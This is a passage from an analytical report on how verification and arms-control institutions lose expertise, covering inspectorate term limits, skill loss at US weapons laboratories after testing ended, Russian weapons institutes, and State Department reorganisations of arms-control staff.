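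The model assumes that the inspectorate stays the same size, fills vacancies immediately and hires only beginners. It also assumes that inspectors become competent all at once and stay competent. Real inspectorates have some empty posts (just under 5% at the CTBTO), and some of their recruits have already done similar work in their home countries. The two years to competence is illustrative. The IAEA's formal training takes about three and a half months, including the time at Los Alamos, but inspectors keep learning on the job. Under a seven-year term, the trained share would be 86% if inspectors took one year to become competent and 57% if they took three.

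The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how long IAEA inspectors stay in practice. When the number of staff is steady, the average stay equals that number divided by the number of recruits each year. Los Alamos usually holds one introductory class a year for IAEA inspectors, for no more than about 25 people. Dividing 275 inspectors by 25 gives an average stay of 11 years. The estimate is rough, because the laboratory may hold extra classes in busy years, but it suggests that the IAEA keeps many inspectors beyond seven years. The OPCW's stricter limit gives it less room to do so.

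### Independence, balance and dependence

Rotation is supposed to make inspectors more independent, and to some extent it probably does, because a government cannot place one of its nationals in a sensitive post and rely on that person's influence for 25 years. But inspectors whose contracts run out need another job, and for nuclear or chemical weapons specialists the most likely employer is often a government. Inspectors who expect to work for a ministry soon have a reason not to embarrass it.

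Goldschmidt's proposal would reduce this pressure. He suggested letting new IAEA staff choose an open-ended contract after a year's probation. The agency could end the contract at any time with proper notice. Specialists with secure jobs might accept that more readily than three years in Vienna with a possible extension. But the proposal would also give managers more power over inspectors and leave fewer vacancies for everyone else.

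Those vacancies are the clearest benefit of rotation. The CTBTO had 221 professionals at the end of 2025, so seven-year terms would open about 32 posts a year, compared with about seven if staff stayed for 30 years. A country that joins late, or is only now training its first specialists, has a far better chance of getting one of its people hired under the shorter term.

Turnover gives an inspectorate only a limited chance to correct a geographic imbalance in its staff. According to the CTBTO's figures, 38.5% of its professionals came from North America and Western Europe, which have 28 of the 196 states it lists, and 14% came from Africa, which has 54. A year earlier, the shares were 38.3% and 14.5%. One year is too short to show a trend, but the CTBTO has been replacing its staff since 1997 and the imbalance remains large. Vacancies do little to help countries that have few qualified applicants.

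Training people before recruiting them deals with that problem more directly. Since 1983 the IAEA has offered a traineeship, now ten months long, aimed especially at young people from states with little or no nuclear industry. The CTBTO gave technical courses and workshops to around 560 people in 2025, many of them from national data centres. Richer countries also prepare their own candidates. Disser's *INL IAEA Pre-Inspector Training Course* describes a 2012 course at Idaho National Laboratory that gave 12 prospective American applicants practice with the IAEA's monitoring equipment.

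Short terms of service also make an inspectorate depend more on the states with the most expertise. The IAEA has to train new inspectors continually, and it sends them all to Los Alamos, a United States laboratory, for measurement training. This makes technical sense because few places have the materials and can let foreigners handle them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Los Alamos has used the courses to influence inspections, and it has also taught specialists from the Chinese nuclear authority. The larger risk is that the United States could stop offering the course, which the IAEA would struggle to replace.

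Secondees raise a sharper conflict of interest, because their salaries come from governments that the inspectorate may have to judge or whose rivals it inspects. UNMOVIC employed its own staff and still got training sites and satellite images from governments. But it had only one country to inspect, and almost three years to prepare before it was allowed in. The IAEA would need a much larger regular budget to pay for everything its 24 support programmes provide.

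The case for a strict time limit depends on whether people can keep practising their skills after they leave. A seismologist who leaves the CTBTO can work at a university or a geological survey and return as a consultant or a member of the roster. An inspector who has learned to recognise a disguised chemical weapons plant has far fewer places to practise. The OPCW therefore loses more expertise under the same limit than the CTBTO does, and exceptions for inspectors make more sense than exceptions spread evenly across the staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who want an international AI inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW, advise its designers to learn from the seven-year limit.

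## What did the weapons laboratories lose after the Cold War?

Most specialists at the American weapons laboratories stayed after the Cold War, but the nuclear tests that had kept them in practice stopped in 1992. Since then, the laboratories have had to vouch for the stockpile, the warheads the country keeps in service, without exploding any of them. Inspectorates with fixed terms have nearly the opposite problem, because they lose people while the work goes on.

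As early as December 1993, a federal safety board formally recommended keeping access to nuclear weapons experts, according to the Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*. The board closed the matter in April 1999, a month after a larger inquiry had found that the department still had no systematic way of reaching these experts once they left.

### Counting the people

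That larger inquiry was the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, Admiral Henry Chiles. Congress had asked it how to recruit and keep the people who could maintain the stockpile without testing. In 1998 its members visited all eight sites in the weapons complex: the three laboratories, the Nevada Test Site and four production plants. They held about 75 focus groups with more than 1,000 people and spoke privately with at least 100. They also sent a survey to 10,700 people, of whom 5,733 replied. In addition, they questioned university placement officers and students, and compared the sites with outside employers such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

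The sites supplied the age and hiring figures, and they stood to gain from a finding that they needed more money. But a headcount depends less on judgement than a claim about a warhead's reliability does.

The commission found that 34% of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with a little over 20% of all American scientists and engineers. Warhead designers were probably older still. According to the commission's main text, more than 60% of the designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65, but an appendix lists only 22 of Livermore's 56 designers as over 50, and three as under 35. Both figures can be right only if the Los Alamos designers were much older than Livermore's, or if the commission defined designers in two different ways.

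Employment in the weapons programme fell by about half between 1990 and 1998, but the change was very uneven. The Nevada Test Site lost more than half its employees in the last five of those years, while the weapons staff at Los Alamos grew by 13.5%, partly because the laboratory took on production work. Total employment in the programme is therefore a poor guide to what the laboratories lost.

### Why experience drained away

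When nuclear testing ended in 1992, weapons designers lost both their practice and the means of judging their skill. Before then, a designer predicted what a warhead would do, and an explosion showed whether the prediction was right. George Miller of Livermore told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*, 2000) that careers had been "made and broken" at the test site. The Chiles Commission reported wide agreement that a new designer needed five years or more beside experienced colleagues before working independently. Without tests, only those colleagues' opinions could show whether the new designer was ready. Skills can fade this way even if nobody leaves. A government body that tests AI models would face the same problem if developers stopped giving it models to test.

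Managers cut staff in the least painful way, by offering early retirement and hiring very few people. From 1993 to 1996, the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee hired 60 people for weapons work and lost more than 1,200. The Chiles Commission estimated that the three laboratories needed about 350 recruits a year, or 5% of their weapons staff, to stay the same size. Between 1993 and 1998, their average hiring rates were 2.9 to 3.8%. Hiring at Los Alamos and Livermore had recovered by 1998, but the new recruits were beginners and lacked the experience that people hired five years earlier would have had.

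The hiring freeze did more damage because so many of the remaining staff were between 40 and 60 and would retire at around the same time. Newcomers learned mainly by working with experienced people, and the commission worried that too few veterans would be left to teach them once hiring picked up. The sites listed 43 "fragile" skills for which they already had worryingly few experienced people.

At first, the laboratories lost few staff to better offers elsewhere. In 1998 only 2 to 3% of staff left for reasons other than retirement or layoffs. Among those under 35, the rate was below 4% at Los Alamos and Livermore but 8% at Sandia. Competition from other employers mostly hurt recruitment. Average salary offers to computer science graduates rose by 12% that year, and the contractors running the laboratories could not easily match them because the Energy Department now controlled the contractors'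 pay and benefits in detail. Some recruits spent long periods on unrelated work while they waited for security clearances. The country had no general shortage of candidates. The weapons complex needed about 500 new weapons specialists a year, and more than 140,000 Americans a year were graduating in relevant subjects.

Uncertainty about the mission also put people off. Staff told the commission that they doubted the government's long-term commitment to nuclear weapons, the survival of their sites and the security of their jobs. Students did not object to weapons work but knew very little about it. One had heard that it involved dismantling weapons but did not know what that meant.

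Only four of the commission's twelve recommendations dealt directly with hiring, pay and training. The others included a clear national commitment, a long-term work plan, simpler management and closer attention from Congress, because the commissioners thought that good people would not join a programme without a visible future. They wanted the sites to hire before the retirements came and contractors to have more freedom over pay. They also proposed a paid reserve of former weapons workers, who would keep their clearances and return for a week or two each year to do real work beside current staff. UNMOVIC's roster, begun soon afterwards, did not bring its members back each year to do real work.

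Two years later a stockpile review panel chaired by John Foster (2001) still found "deep morale and personnel problems". Its five members included Harold Agnew and James Schlesinger, who had both argued against President Carter's test ban, so the panel was hardly neutral. But the National Academies reported much the same difficulty in 2002, finding that the laboratories and plants were struggling to keep and replace their best technical people because of attractive private careers and doubts about the future of the weapons programme.

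Ten years later, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported that the number of people in the laboratory programmes had risen and then fallen back to near its 1998 level. But the share of the laboratories' "essential workers" who were over 50 had grown from 34% to 40% in about a decade. Between 2002 and 2010, integrated computing staff had fallen by half at Livermore and by two-thirds at Los Alamos. The council also pointed out that the kinds of expertise staff have matter more than the number of staff, and that data on expertise are hard to find.

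### Which losses touched verification

Most of these figures describe the weapons workforce as a whole. The Chiles Commission focused on the stockpile, and many of its 43 fragile skills, such as metal plating, plasma cleaning and pressing high explosives, have no obvious use in checking a treaty. Counting them as lost verification expertise would greatly exaggerate the loss.

Some of the skills overlap with those needed for verification. Los Alamos was short of people who could model how stress waves depend on the size and geology of a test cavity, a skill also useful for judging how much a cavity could muffle a secret explosion. Many of the Nevada site's ten fragile skills concerned the instruments that record an explosion at close range. The crews who measured explosions by cable in 1988 needed related skills, but a complete test ban would leave such crews with nothing to measure.

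The National Research Council noted that assessments of how a country might evade a test ban rely on some of the same laboratory staff as the weapons programme. When a weapons designer retires, the government loses someone who can vouch for its own warheads and imagine how another country would hide a test.

The overlap is clearest in radiochemistry, the chemistry of radioactive materials. After a test, radiochemists collected debris, separated the elements in it and measured the radioactive isotopes to determine how well the device had worked. Analysts checking a treaty use much the same methods on debris from a suspected foreign test to establish whether the explosion was nuclear. According to the National Research Council's *Assuring a Future U.S.-Based Nuclear and Radiochemistry Expertise* (2012), only about 20 nuclear and radiochemists remained in the weapons programme, far fewer than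 before 1992. Many others had retired without passing on much of what they knew, because they had no regular work in which to teach it.

Others had moved into environmental work, materials science or nonproliferation, which includes checking that countries do not secretly acquire nuclear weapons. Verification therefore gained some people at first. But the weapons programme had trained them, and it no longer had tests to train their successors on. The council expected other national security programmes to become less and less able to borrow the weapons programme's staff.

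The same study collected figures on the ages of several groups, which show that verification specialists were ageing too:

| Group | Year | Older staff |
|---|---|---|
| Essential workers at Energy Department laboratories | 2007 | 40% over 50 |
| Essential nuclear employees at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 2007 | 57% over 50 |
| International safeguards specialists at nine laboratories | 2009 | 41% aged 55 or over |
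| Laboratory staff with nuclear and radiochemistry skills | About 2011 | 16 to 30% aged 55 or over, depending on the laboratory |

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had absorbed the missile inspectors in 1998, although its essential nuclear employees also did many other jobs. The most worrying group was the safeguards specialists, who support the IAEA's inspections. They numbered only about 250, fewer than a fifth were 44 or younger, and most had learned the subject without formal training. By then the Energy Department had begun programmes to recruit younger people. These figures exclude the diplomats and treaty analysts whom the government was also losing.

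University seismologists, by contrast, still got plenty of practice from earthquakes, but their funding had shrunk. Research on estimating the size of Soviet tests typically received about $15 million a year in the 1970s and 1980s. From 2003 to 2011, the Air Force's research programme on detecting explosions had a basic budget of $4 million to $7 million a year, not adjusted for inflation and excluding occasional additions by Congress. Its task had also become harder, because analysts now had to look for much smaller explosions all over the world.

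The Energy Department was still spending more than $100 million a year on verification research, nearly all of it at the national laboratories, and the National Research Council credited that spending with significant improvements in detection. Even so, some of the laboratories' narrowest specialities nearly had no one to take over from the existing experts.

### Knowledge that leaves with people

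The laboratories tried to save what their older staff knew. They put data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests into computer archives and filmed interviews with retiring designers. A Los Alamos archivist told Air & Space Forces Magazine that many details had existed "almost in the realm of folklore". Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes in its weapons magazine how it continues to preserve, protect and share this knowledge.

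The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that archives could never save all of the laboratories' knowledge. They distinguished tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which they defined as information "that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People can copy explicit knowledge without meeting whoever produced it.

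MacKenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists expected that it would be hard to produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium but easy to turn it into a bomb. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

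If much of the skill lies in such work, people learn it by working with others who already have it. When a generation stops designing and testing weapons and then retires without successors, the skill is lost even if every document survives. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this limited sense. The physics would still be known, and a determined state could relearn the rest, but that would take time and money.

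The best-known test of the argument is Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 submarine missile warhead. Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, which draws on open sources, places it between the warhead's two stages and calls it crucial to reaching the designed yield. In 2000 the government decided to make Fogbank again so that it could refurbish the W76. The original factory had closed years earlier, its staff had kept poor records, and many of the scientists who understood the process had retired. By then the government had lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of the process, according to a 2009 Los Alamos article summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

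The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts that engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests. That September the agency in charge made Fogbank a top priority, and about a year later, after spending another $69 million, it had a method that worked. Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) reported that the Y-12 plant completed its first set of refurbished W76 parts in August 2008, more than a year late.

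The Los Alamos article traced the problem to a missing impurity. The finished material needed it, but the modern process removed it by cleaning one of the ingredients more thoroughly than the old process had. The original workers had not realised that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect handover would have left it out. Fogbank therefore differs slightly from the case MacKenzie and Spinardi described. The old factory had been getting the right result partly by luck, and only continued production would have preserved it.

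Critics of the weapons programme blame the problems with Fogbank at least partly on low priority and poor management. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the government recovered Fogbank as soon as it gave the job some emphasis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points to a 2009 report by Congress's auditors, which suggested that poor planning and management contributed at least as much as the lack of trained staff. Both groups were responding to people who cited Fogbank to argue for new warheads or facilities. The dates partly support them, since the work had ordinary priority for seven years and took only about one more year after its priority was raised.

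The recovery shows that weapons knowledge is seldom lost for good, but for verification the delay matters more than the eventual success. A refurbishment programme can wait eight years for a material, while a government may have only weeks to decide whether a rival has broken a treaty. Inspectors also can't keep trying as the engineers did, by making and testing another batch, because they can't re-inspect a warhead that the other side has since dismantled.

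Some people who study disarmament see forgetting as useful because they want disarmament to be irreversible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of dismantling a weapons complex so that nobody can easily rebuild it. But a state that lets its weapons knowledge fade also becomes worse at checking other states' warheads, so any plan for deep cuts would have to keep some experts in practice. Britain's weapons establishment trained younger designers by having staff design a complete new warhead that the government did not intend to build. American laboratories tried similar exercises, but the National Research Council reported that budget pressure and management by short-term goals undermined them.

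### Russia's closed cities

Russia's weapons scientists worked in ten closed cities and had suffered a much worse fall in income and status. Bukharin (1999), in *Stewards and Custodians*, published these age figures for researchers at the two warhead design institutes:

| Institute | Under 30 in 1985 | Under 30 in 1994 | Over 50 in 1985 | Over 50 in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNIIEF, Arzamas-16 | 10.4% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 34.5% |
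| VNIITF, Snezhinsk | 3.6% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 54.7% |

The share of staff over 50 at VNIIEF was about the same as in the American weapons complex a few years later. It was more alarming that researchers under 30 had nearly disappeared. Bukharin calculated that without new hiring, VNIITF would have fewer than half its staff left by 2005. He acknowledged that the data were weak. Some Russian experts had given the average age as 45 at VNIITF and 55 at VNIIEF, which would mean VNIIEF had the older staff.

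American managers had paid older staff to retire early, but in Russia pensions were so small and irregular that most people kept working. About 20% of VNIIEF's workforce had passed retirement age, and managers did not want to dismiss veterans in cities with few other jobs. They therefore had few vacancies for young people, who in any case could earn more outside the weapons complex. A warhead factory in the same city as VNIIEF had lost about 30% of its workforce over several years. VNIIEF's director thought an extra $500 a year for each pensioner could solve the problem, but the government was in a budget crisis.

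Bukharin warned that a shortage of experts could complicate warhead transparency, the arrangements that let another country confirm what is happening to warheads. Without people who knew what a foreign inspector could safely measure, a cautious host country would probably refuse most measurements.

He presented this as a long-term danger. The complex still had too many people in 1999, and the government planned to cut its defence workforce from 75,000 to 40,000 by 2005. A ministry survey had found more than 90% of key positions filled. Exemption from military service was attracting graduates, and about 180 young specialists had joined VNIIEF in 1998. Joint work with the United States on confirming warhead dismantlement had recently slowed, but Bukharin attributed the slowdown to Russian security concerns.

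### Paying scientists to stay out of trouble

Western governments worried more that impoverished weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. International science centres in Moscow and Kyiv paid the scientists to do civilian research, and the United States ran several programmes to find them permanent civilian jobs. In 1998 about 7,000 leading researchers from Russia's nuclear complex took part in the Moscow centre's projects.

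The evidence on lasting effects is much weaker. According to the Arms Control Association, the programmes could report that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of former Soviet experts, but they never created more than a few thousand jobs. The science centres did not keep an accurate count of jobs or check whether they lasted. When the Moscow centre set up a scheme to create more jobs, over 90% of the money came from US government agencies, most of which wanted short research contracts. The programmes' effect on the danger of scientists selling their knowledge is unknown, because nobody can say how many would have done so without the payments.

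Sources also disagree about who received the money. Bukharin wrote in 1999 that the projects went mainly to senior scientists and neglected the young. The Arms Control Association later described a shift towards younger researchers who expected to stay in the weapons institutes, and criticised it because these researchers were not the people most likely to sell secrets. The accounts may differ because the recipients changed over time.

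Supporting those younger researchers was a reasonable way to keep experts for future verification, though a poor way to stop weapons knowledge from spreading. Bukharin wanted every American programme in Russia to find and support young specialists who would run the complex within ten years. He also understood why Washington hesitated. The skills and facilities needed to dismantle a warhead are also essential for designing one, and in many cases only unacceptably intrusive checks could have ensured that American money paid only for dismantling.

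## How did the State Department lose its arms control specialists?

Warhead specialists worked at the weapons laboratories, while many treaty specialists worked for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which had about 250 employees when the State Department absorbed it in April 1999. The department reorganised these treaty specialists in 2005–06 and again in 2025. Officials intended the 1999 merger and the 2005–06 reorganisation to preserve the specialists' expertise, but much of it disappeared.

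### A separate agency

President Eisenhower tried to run disarmament policy from the White House, and brought in Harold Stassen to coordinate the work of several departments. John Holum, the last director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, says this did not work. In his 2013 article *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, he argues that a single White House official cannot direct another department's staff and budget.

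President Kennedy and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) as an independent agency in 1961. According to Holum, its founders wanted a counterweight to the armed forces and the Defense Department, which had strong institutional reasons to resist any limit on American weapons. They wanted the agency to argue that an agreement removing an adversary's weapons could protect the country better than building more American ones. ACDA's director could argue this to the president even when the Secretary of State disagreed.

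The agency researched possible agreements, helped negotiate them and monitored how they worked. Its office for nuclear talks with Moscow employed leading weapons experts at high grades. Its lawyers kept a full record of past negotiations, which is useful when two governments dispute what a clause means. The law that created the agency, as later amended, also lets the government hire people with "special technical expertise" without the usual civil service competition.

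The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, written a month before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, says that ACDA framed the American options for the treaty and that there would probably not have been a signing ceremony without the agency's technical expertise and institutional memory. But it also describes the agency as in decline. Foreign governments were taking important business elsewhere, and ACDA could pay for much less research than in the 1960s and 1970s.

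That decline was part of the case for abolishing the agency. The Cold War was over, new arms control treaties were becoming rarer, and Washington wanted foreign policy agencies that worked faster and cost less. Specialists might also have more influence inside a large department than in a small agency that others could ignore.

### The terms of the 1999 merger

Congress authorised the merger in October 1998, and it took effect on 1 April 1999, according to the Office of the Historian's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control*. Holum's team had negotiated the terms with the State Department, aiming to keep an independent voice for arms control at the top of the government and to protect the technical experts' jobs and careers.

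The last dispute was over the new under secretary who would lead the specialists. ACDA wanted this official to be able to disagree with the Secretary of State in front of the president. The department's negotiators found the idea shocking, if not laughable. Holum raised the idea with Secretary Madeleine Albright as they drove to a White House meeting, where they argued opposite positions. On the way back, she told him that it had worked well and that they should go ahead with the plan.

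The department set up an arms control bureau, which dealt mainly with treaties, and a nonproliferation bureau, which tried to stop dangerous weapons from spreading to more countries. Congress worried that verification would get too little attention, so in 2000 part of the arms control bureau became a separate Bureau of Verification and Compliance.

The under secretary's direct access to the president did not last. Holum gives the example of the 2005–07 talks on nuclear cooperation with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The department's nonproliferation experts warned that the deal would weaken American credibility in enforcing the treaty, but the department favoured the deal and the experts had no way to take their objection higher. Holum accepts that the government would almost certainly have approved the deal anyway, though perhaps on stricter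 terms.

### Idle experts and overworked ones

Five years after the merger, the State Department's Office of Inspector General examined all three bureaus, which had about 352 employees between them. In *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004), it praised the staff, some of whom their colleagues called "national treasures", but found the work badly distributed. The nonproliferation bureau was overworked, the verification bureau wanted many more people, and some members of the arms control bureau were embarrassed by how little they had to do.

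The arms control bureau had lost most of its nuclear work. The only new nuclear treaty since the merger, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, was three pages long, compared with hundreds for START I, and a small group of senior officials had negotiated it. American representatives who had once spent months at a time in Geneva now went for a few weeks a year. The office responsible for strategic negotiations had gradually shrunk by half, and one of its remaining officers had spent three years as an assistant in the bureau's front office. Younger people were leaving for bureaus and agencies that seemed to offer more challenging work. Specialists who still had jobs were getting out of practice, as those at the laboratories had after nuclear testing stopped.

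Arms control work could also return without much warning. In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The arms control bureau's chemical weapons experts played a large part in dismantling the chemical programme, and most of the verification bureau worked on the Libyan effort at some point.

The verification bureau had 82 permanent posts in May 2004, 20 of them vacant, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004). By the bureau's count, only 34 of the posts covered its core policy work. It also had about a dozen staff on loan, including some from Los Alamos and Sandia. The bureau had to report to Congress each year on whether other countries were keeping their agreements, but its report for 2000 and 2001 arrived in June 2003. The inspectors attributed the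 delays to an overambitious agenda and a slow process for clearing the text with other agencies, and did not cite the vacancies as a cause.

They also found that money and hiring rules meant for specialists had been used for other purposes. The new bureaus inherited about $1 million a year from ACDA's reserve for outside research on arms control. In fiscal year 2002, $573,000 of the arms control bureau's money went to renovating the verification bureau's offices, which the verification bureau defended as a proper use of the reserve. The arms control bureau had apparently appointed generalists under a special authority meant for hiring technical experts.

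The inspectors blamed the department's structure. Nobody had written down what each bureau was responsible for, so the bureaus fought over the same subjects. At one 2004 conference, foreign delegations had to work out for themselves which American official spoke for the government. The Office of Inspector General recommended merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and turning the verification bureau into a smaller, specialised office that reported directly to the Secretary of State.

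Holum blames the leadership of John Bolton, who became under secretary in 2001. He says Bolton openly disdained formal arms control, relied on officials who shared his views and let other offices languish. An article published by the Arms Control Association also says that Bolton encouraged the arms control and verification bureaus to encroach on the nonproliferation bureau's work because he had come to distrust that bureau. Both explanations are plausible, but with few treaties to negotiate, even a better-run bureau would have had underemployed treaty experts in 2004. Its managers would still have had to decide how many to keep for the next negotiation, and the inspectors found no strategic plan for how best to use the bureau's staff.

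### The merger of 2005–06

The department merged the two bureaus in late 2005. Congress insisted on expanding the verification bureau, which the inspectors had suggested shrinking, so it took over some treaty work and became the Bureau of Verification, Compliance and Implementation. The whole reorganisation affected 440 posts.

Congress's auditors examined the results in GAO's *State Department* (2009). The department had told Congress that it wanted to focus on threats that had emerged since 2001, reduce inefficiency, make management less top-heavy and remove overlap between bureaus. It had set no measurable targets for any of these, so it could not show that it had achieved them. GAO compared staff lists from October 2004 and late 2008:

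| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and functions | 30 | 26 |
| All posts | 440 | 434 |
| Civil service posts | 313 | 307 |
| Foreign Service (diplomatic) posts | 48 | 43 |
| Secondees, military staff and interns | 48 | 44 |
| Contracted employees | 30 | 40 |
| Senior executives: civil servants | 21 | 13 |
| Senior executives: diplomats | 6 | 7 |
| One rank below: civil servants | 56 | 75 |
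| One rank below: diplomats | 8 | 5 |

The figure of 26 offices comes from GAO's text, but its detailed table adds up to 25. The number of senior executives fell from 27 to 20, while the total in the top two ranks rose from 91 to 100, so whether management became less top-heavy depends on which ranks are counted.

Between 2004 and 2008, the total number of posts barely changed, but the number of people in them fell. Vacancies rose from 10% to 17% of civil service posts and from 17% to 28% of diplomatic ones. Those rates imply about 322 permanent staff at work in 2004 and about 286 in 2008, a fall of 11%. The merged bureau also housed the whole group's administrative office, which grew from 44 posts to 50. Excluding that office, the merged bureau had 241 posts in 2008, compared with 270 in the two bureaus it replaced.

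In the 2006 budget year, 12% of the merged bureau's civil servants retired or left, compared with a department average of about 8% over several years. With the 215 civil service posts the bureau had in 2008, the higher rate would mean about nine more departures a year. Even a few departures can matter because expertise sits in small offices. GAO had reported earlier in 2009 that the office overseeing the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost nine of its 14 staff in the reorganisation, which limited its ability to follow the IAEA's programme of technical help to member states. Officials said the offices for regional affairs and threat reduction had also lost a great deal of expertise.

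Few of the managers stayed either. Of the 24 office directors and special representatives in the two merged bureaus in 2004, only five still worked in this part of the department four years later. Some would have left anyway, since diplomats change posts regularly. The department hired a few former employees back as contractors, and by 2008 they were seven of the 38 contractors in the two bureaus.

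A senior official who had helped run the merger cited two staff cuts to GAO as evidence of greater efficiency. The staff for strategic arms talks with Russia had gone from 22 people in three offices to four in one office, and the staff for multilateral arms control had fallen from 28 to 18. The smaller staff suited the workload of 2006, but START I was due to expire in 2009, so the department had cut its team for strategic talks about three years before it would need a replacement treaty. Enough negotiating skill survived somewhere in the government to conclude that replacement, New START, in 2010, which Holum counts among the Obama administration's major achievements.

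### How the department handled its people

GAO also judged the merger against eight practices that it had drawn from successful mergers in business and government. The department followed one, support from the top, because two Secretaries of State in succession had approved the plan. It partly followed two, by appointing a team to run the merger and by keeping staff informed. It did not follow the other five:

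- involving employees
- agreeing on guiding principles at the start
- setting goals and a timetable
- defining the new organisation's mission
- holding managers responsible for the results

The team at first consisted of four political appointees. None of them had run a reorganisation before, and they met in near secrecy. They worked from a nine-page guide, eight pages of which dealt with placing staff in jobs. A study of the bureaus' workload had been ready since September 2004, but nobody gave it to them. They asked employees which jobs they wanted before anyone had written the final job descriptions.

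The team also chose acting office directors without competition and passed over several experienced officials. In October 2005 eleven employees wrote to senior managers that morale was poor and that they doubted the process was impartial. The employees had asked the department to suspend the merger, but it only added a career official to the team and let personnel specialists and lawyers join the team's discussions.

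GAO said only that the lack of confidence may have contributed to the departures. Its guidance warns that productivity normally falls just after a merger and that an organisation has to recruit its key people again. That is a serious risk for a group of specialists who take years to replace. The State Department accepted GAO's criticisms and promised to follow the eight practices in future.

The workload problem also persisted after the merger. A 2006 review found that three former nonproliferation offices were still overloaded, and many staff thought the treaty offices that had moved to the verification bureau still had too little work. As of July 2009, ten years after ACDA was abolished, the department's official manual had never described what any of these bureaus did.

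### Diplomats and experts

In *Organizing for Arms Control*, a Harvard study based on interviews and case studies, Ratz (2013) argues that the loss of an independent agency weakened the government's ability to analyse arms control problems. In passages that Holum quotes, Ratz describes a "crowding out" of technical experts. Ratz and Holum both attribute this to the difference between the department's two kinds of career staff. Foreign Service officers are diplomats who move to a new post about every three years and expect to master each new subject quickly. Civil servants stay in one field and can build expertise over decades.

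The reorganisations left fewer senior posts, and diplomats took a growing share of them. Civil servants drafted talking points and answered questions while generalists led the negotiations and ran the offices. The most capable experts saw that they would not be promoted, so they left or never applied. The department then sent less prepared people to argue with foreign governments and other American agencies. Holum thinks an expert can learn to negotiate more easily than a diplomat on a three-year posting can learn the substance of arms control.

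GAO's staff tables support part of this account. Between 2004 and 2008, civil servants lost eight of their 21 senior posts, and no other senior posts were cut. Diplomats gained one post and filled two that had been vacant, so the number of senior diplomats working rose from four to seven. Promotion also became harder for experts. For every senior civil service post, there were 2.7 civil servants in the rank just below in 2004 and 5.8 in 2008.

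The number of diplomats working in these bureaus fell from 40 to 31, partly because the department needed people for Iraq and Afghanistan, and the tables do not show diplomats displacing anyone at lower levels. Poor promotion prospects also gave diplomats good reason to stay away. In 2004 and 2005, about 12% of those in the nonproliferation bureau were promoted each year, compared with 40% in the regional bureaus. From 2006 to 2008, the merged bureau had only two such promotions in total. Holum acknowledges that diplomats who spent years learning arms control often saw their careers stall.

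In 2004, inspectors saw a shortage of diplomats as the problem in the arms control bureau, which had only two in Washington. They thought people with experience of negotiation and foreign governments would be a strong asset. They also blamed poor promotion prospects on the large number of senior civil servants, many from ACDA, who held the posts that younger colleagues hoped to reach. Holum blames the loss of those posts. Both explanations can be right, because younger experts first had to wait behind the ACDA veterans and then found that many of the veterans' posts no longer existed.

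The record supports a narrower version of the argument, that the department closed the experts' path to senior posts without making the work attractive to diplomats, so neither group had much reason to make a career of arms control. GAO's figures stop in 2008, and the balance may have shifted further towards diplomats by the time Ratz and Holum wrote. Both also wanted to revive something like ACDA, and Holum was defending an agency he had led and a merger plan he had negotiated.

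Holum also complained that after 2008 the department combined the verification bureau's work with treaty negotiation. The most senior official who dealt only with verification was now a deputy assistant secretary, one rank lower than before. The same assistant secretary often decided both whether to conclude a treaty and whether it was verifiable, and an official who wants to conclude a treaty has a reason to judge it verifiable. The inspectors of 2004 had also wanted to abolish the verification bureau, but they would have kept its head independent and subject to Senate confirmation.

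### The 2025 restructuring

By 2025 the department again had two bureaus in this field, one for International Security and Nonproliferation and one for Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio released a plan to merge them. The plan would also make the under secretary who oversees arms control responsible for counterterrorism, international law enforcement, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. That bureau would build on the work of an envoy who had coordinated policy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The department's AI security staff and arms control specialists would therefore share an under secretary.

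Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former deputy assistant secretaries in the department, defended the reorganisation in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* but worried about the proposed staff cuts. They argued that having one assistant secretary instead of two would do little harm, because the main obstacles to arms control were in Moscow and Beijing. The boundary between the bureaus was also hard to explain, since both had offices working on biological weapons and on multilateral nuclear affairs. They thought funding and support for the staff would matter far more than whether the bureaus merged.

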